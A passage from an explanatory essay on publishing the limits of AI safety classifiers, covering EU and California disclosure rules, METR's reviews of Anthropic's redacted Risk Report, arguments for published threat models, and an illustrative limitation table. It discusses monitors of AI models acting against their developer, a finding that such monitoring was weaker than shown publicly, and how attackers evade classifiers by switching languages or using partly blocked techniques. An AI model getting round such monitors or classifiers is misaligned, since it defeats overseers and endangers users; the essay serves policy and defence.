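The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 15 requires online platforms and other intermediaries, except most small firms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must state the tools' purposes, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. They must also give the accuracy figures for each official EU language, so they couldn't rely on the figures in the gpt-oss-safeguard report alone.

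Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or error, so platforms can choose definitions that make their figures look good. A platform that counts only successful user appeals as errors will report false positives but almost no false negatives.

Article 42 also lets the largest platforms remove sensitive passages, but only from certain other documents, chiefly their risk assessments, the measures they took in response, and independent audit reports. They may do so if publication could reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission and the national regulator must still receive the full text, with reasons for each removal. This exception doesn't cover the accuracy figures under Article 15, so the Act treats error rates as safe to publish and detailed risk assessments as possibly unsafe.

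California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The larger ones must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Under SB 53, unlike under the European rule, a regulator doesn't automatically receive the full text. SB 53 also doesn't specifically require error rates for classifiers, so a developer can comply without publishing the numbers a customer would most want.

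### Redaction with an outside reader

Readers of a redacted document can't judge whether the missing passages would change their minds, but someone who has read the original can tell them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an opportunity to do this.

One part of the report assesses the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against the company's intentions and cause a catastrophe. The assessment relies partly on systems that monitor the models' work inside the company. These systems monitor AI models rather than customers, but publishing their failures raises the same problem as publishing a classifier's misses.

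Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

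The redactions therefore made the safeguards look better than they were, whether or not Anthropic intended this. Outside review corrected that impression without revealing the examples, so readers know to trust the monitoring less but learn almost nothing specific that would help them evade it.

The terms of the review were weak, however. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but under the same terms a company could veto a harsher review, and the public might never know it existed.

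By November, METR had obtained better terms for reviewing another part of the report, on the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also saw extensive internal data that was not in the report. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

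A statement about redactions can be very short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Neither the Digital Services Act's exception nor SB 53 guarantees the public such a statement from an independent reader. Adding one would take little effort and reveal no technique.

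### The case for publishing threat models

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) propose that software makers publish their threat models, not only error rates. These documents set out what the makers are building, what could go wrong, what they are doing about it and whether they did a good job. In a threat model for a safety classifier, the owner might explain that they expect people to disguise requests and open new accounts, and name the layer meant to deal with each.

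Kohnfelder and Shostack think publishing threat models would help customers most. A hospital could see which threats a supplier has left to the buyer, add its own protection against those, and avoid paying again for protection the supplier already provides. Sharing the threat model under a confidentiality agreement is better than nothing, but it comes too late for buyers who are still comparing products.

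One objection to publishing a threat model is that attackers can use it to plan an attack. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that a document that helps attackers has probably exposed a real flaw, which the owner should fix rather than hide. They add that determined attackers make their own plans, citing the Stuxnet worm, which reached a secret Iranian nuclear facility. The first reply works better for software whose makers can redesign a faulty part than for classifiers, whose owners know that some misses will remain after every repair. Kohnfelder and Shostack also acknowledge that publishing an insufficient protection can make it easier to exploit.

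Another suggestion is to list the threats but keep the protections secret. They object that this amounts to saying "trust us", since readers can't judge a protection they know nothing about. They do accept redacting details. Banknote printers, for example, disclose that notes contain secret features for detecting forgeries, but not what those features are. Leaving out a serious threat altogether is riskier, because attackers may notice the gap and conclude that the owner has no defence against it.

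The evidence for all this is mostly experience. Kohnfelder and Shostack list precedents, including Apple and Google's public document on the risks of their COVID exposure notifications, which they say better informed a heated debate. They did no formal survey and didn't measure any effect on attacks. They also overstate the EU's Cyber Resilience Act when they call it "tantamount to requiring" published threat models from late 2027. The Act requires manufacturers to include a risk assessment in a product's technical documentation, which they keep for the authorities and needn't publish. They must give users a narrower set of information, which includes known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks.

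### An example of a limitation statement

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot with a classifier that blocks requests for help with poisoning someone. The table shows a statement the company could publish beside the details it would show only to regulators and approved reviewers. The figures in the statement are invented for this example.

| Subject | Public statement | Restricted details |
|---|---|---|
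| Scope | The classifier checks all text sent to the chatbot, which accepts no other input. | Design and threshold |
| Test | An outside laboratory tested it in September 2026 on 2,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless requests. | The requests and their scores |
| Misses | It missed 160 harmful requests (8%). Allowing for chance, the rate for requests like these is probably 7–9%. | Misses for each type of request |
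| False alarms | It flagged 250 harmless requests (0.5%), including 40 of 2,000 from health workers (2%). | The flagged requests |
| Languages | It misses under 10% in English, French and Spanish. A slower, more accurate check handles other languages. | Rates for all 12 languages tested |
| Attacks | In 400 hours, paid testers found three techniques that worked on many requests. We have blocked two and partly blocked the third. | Prompts, techniques and repair records |
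| Other safeguards | Staff review accounts that show signs of repeated misuse. | Review triggers |
| Redactions | An independent reviewer read the restricted details and considers our account of the third technique too optimistic. | The reviewer's full comments |
| Validity | We confirmed on December 1 that the classifier was running on all traffic. These figures expire in March 2027. | Monitoring logs |

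A customer can use these numbers to plan. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests will produce about 92 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so automatically closing every flagged account would wrongly close many accounts. A nurse can see that false alarms are four times as common for health workers as for users overall, and can ask the company to fix this.

The statement lists the languages in which the classifier works well but doesn't rank the rest. An attacker can switch languages in seconds, so naming the worst one would help them evade the classifier. OpenAI's figures by race are different because they describe something an offender can't alter in an existing picture. Attackers could still guess that the unlisted languages are weaker, so the second check has to be good enough to stop them from benefiting from that guess. If the company has no such check, it should add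 one before publishing the statement.

It is uncomfortable to admit that the third technique still partly works, but attackers already assume that something does. The admission doesn't reveal what the technique is or which requests it unlocks. It does give a hospital a reason to keep its own safeguards, and the reviewer's disagreement makes it harder for the company to play down the problem.

The measure in the last row guards against lapses like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its chemical and biological risk ratings after disclosing an eleven-month classifier gap.
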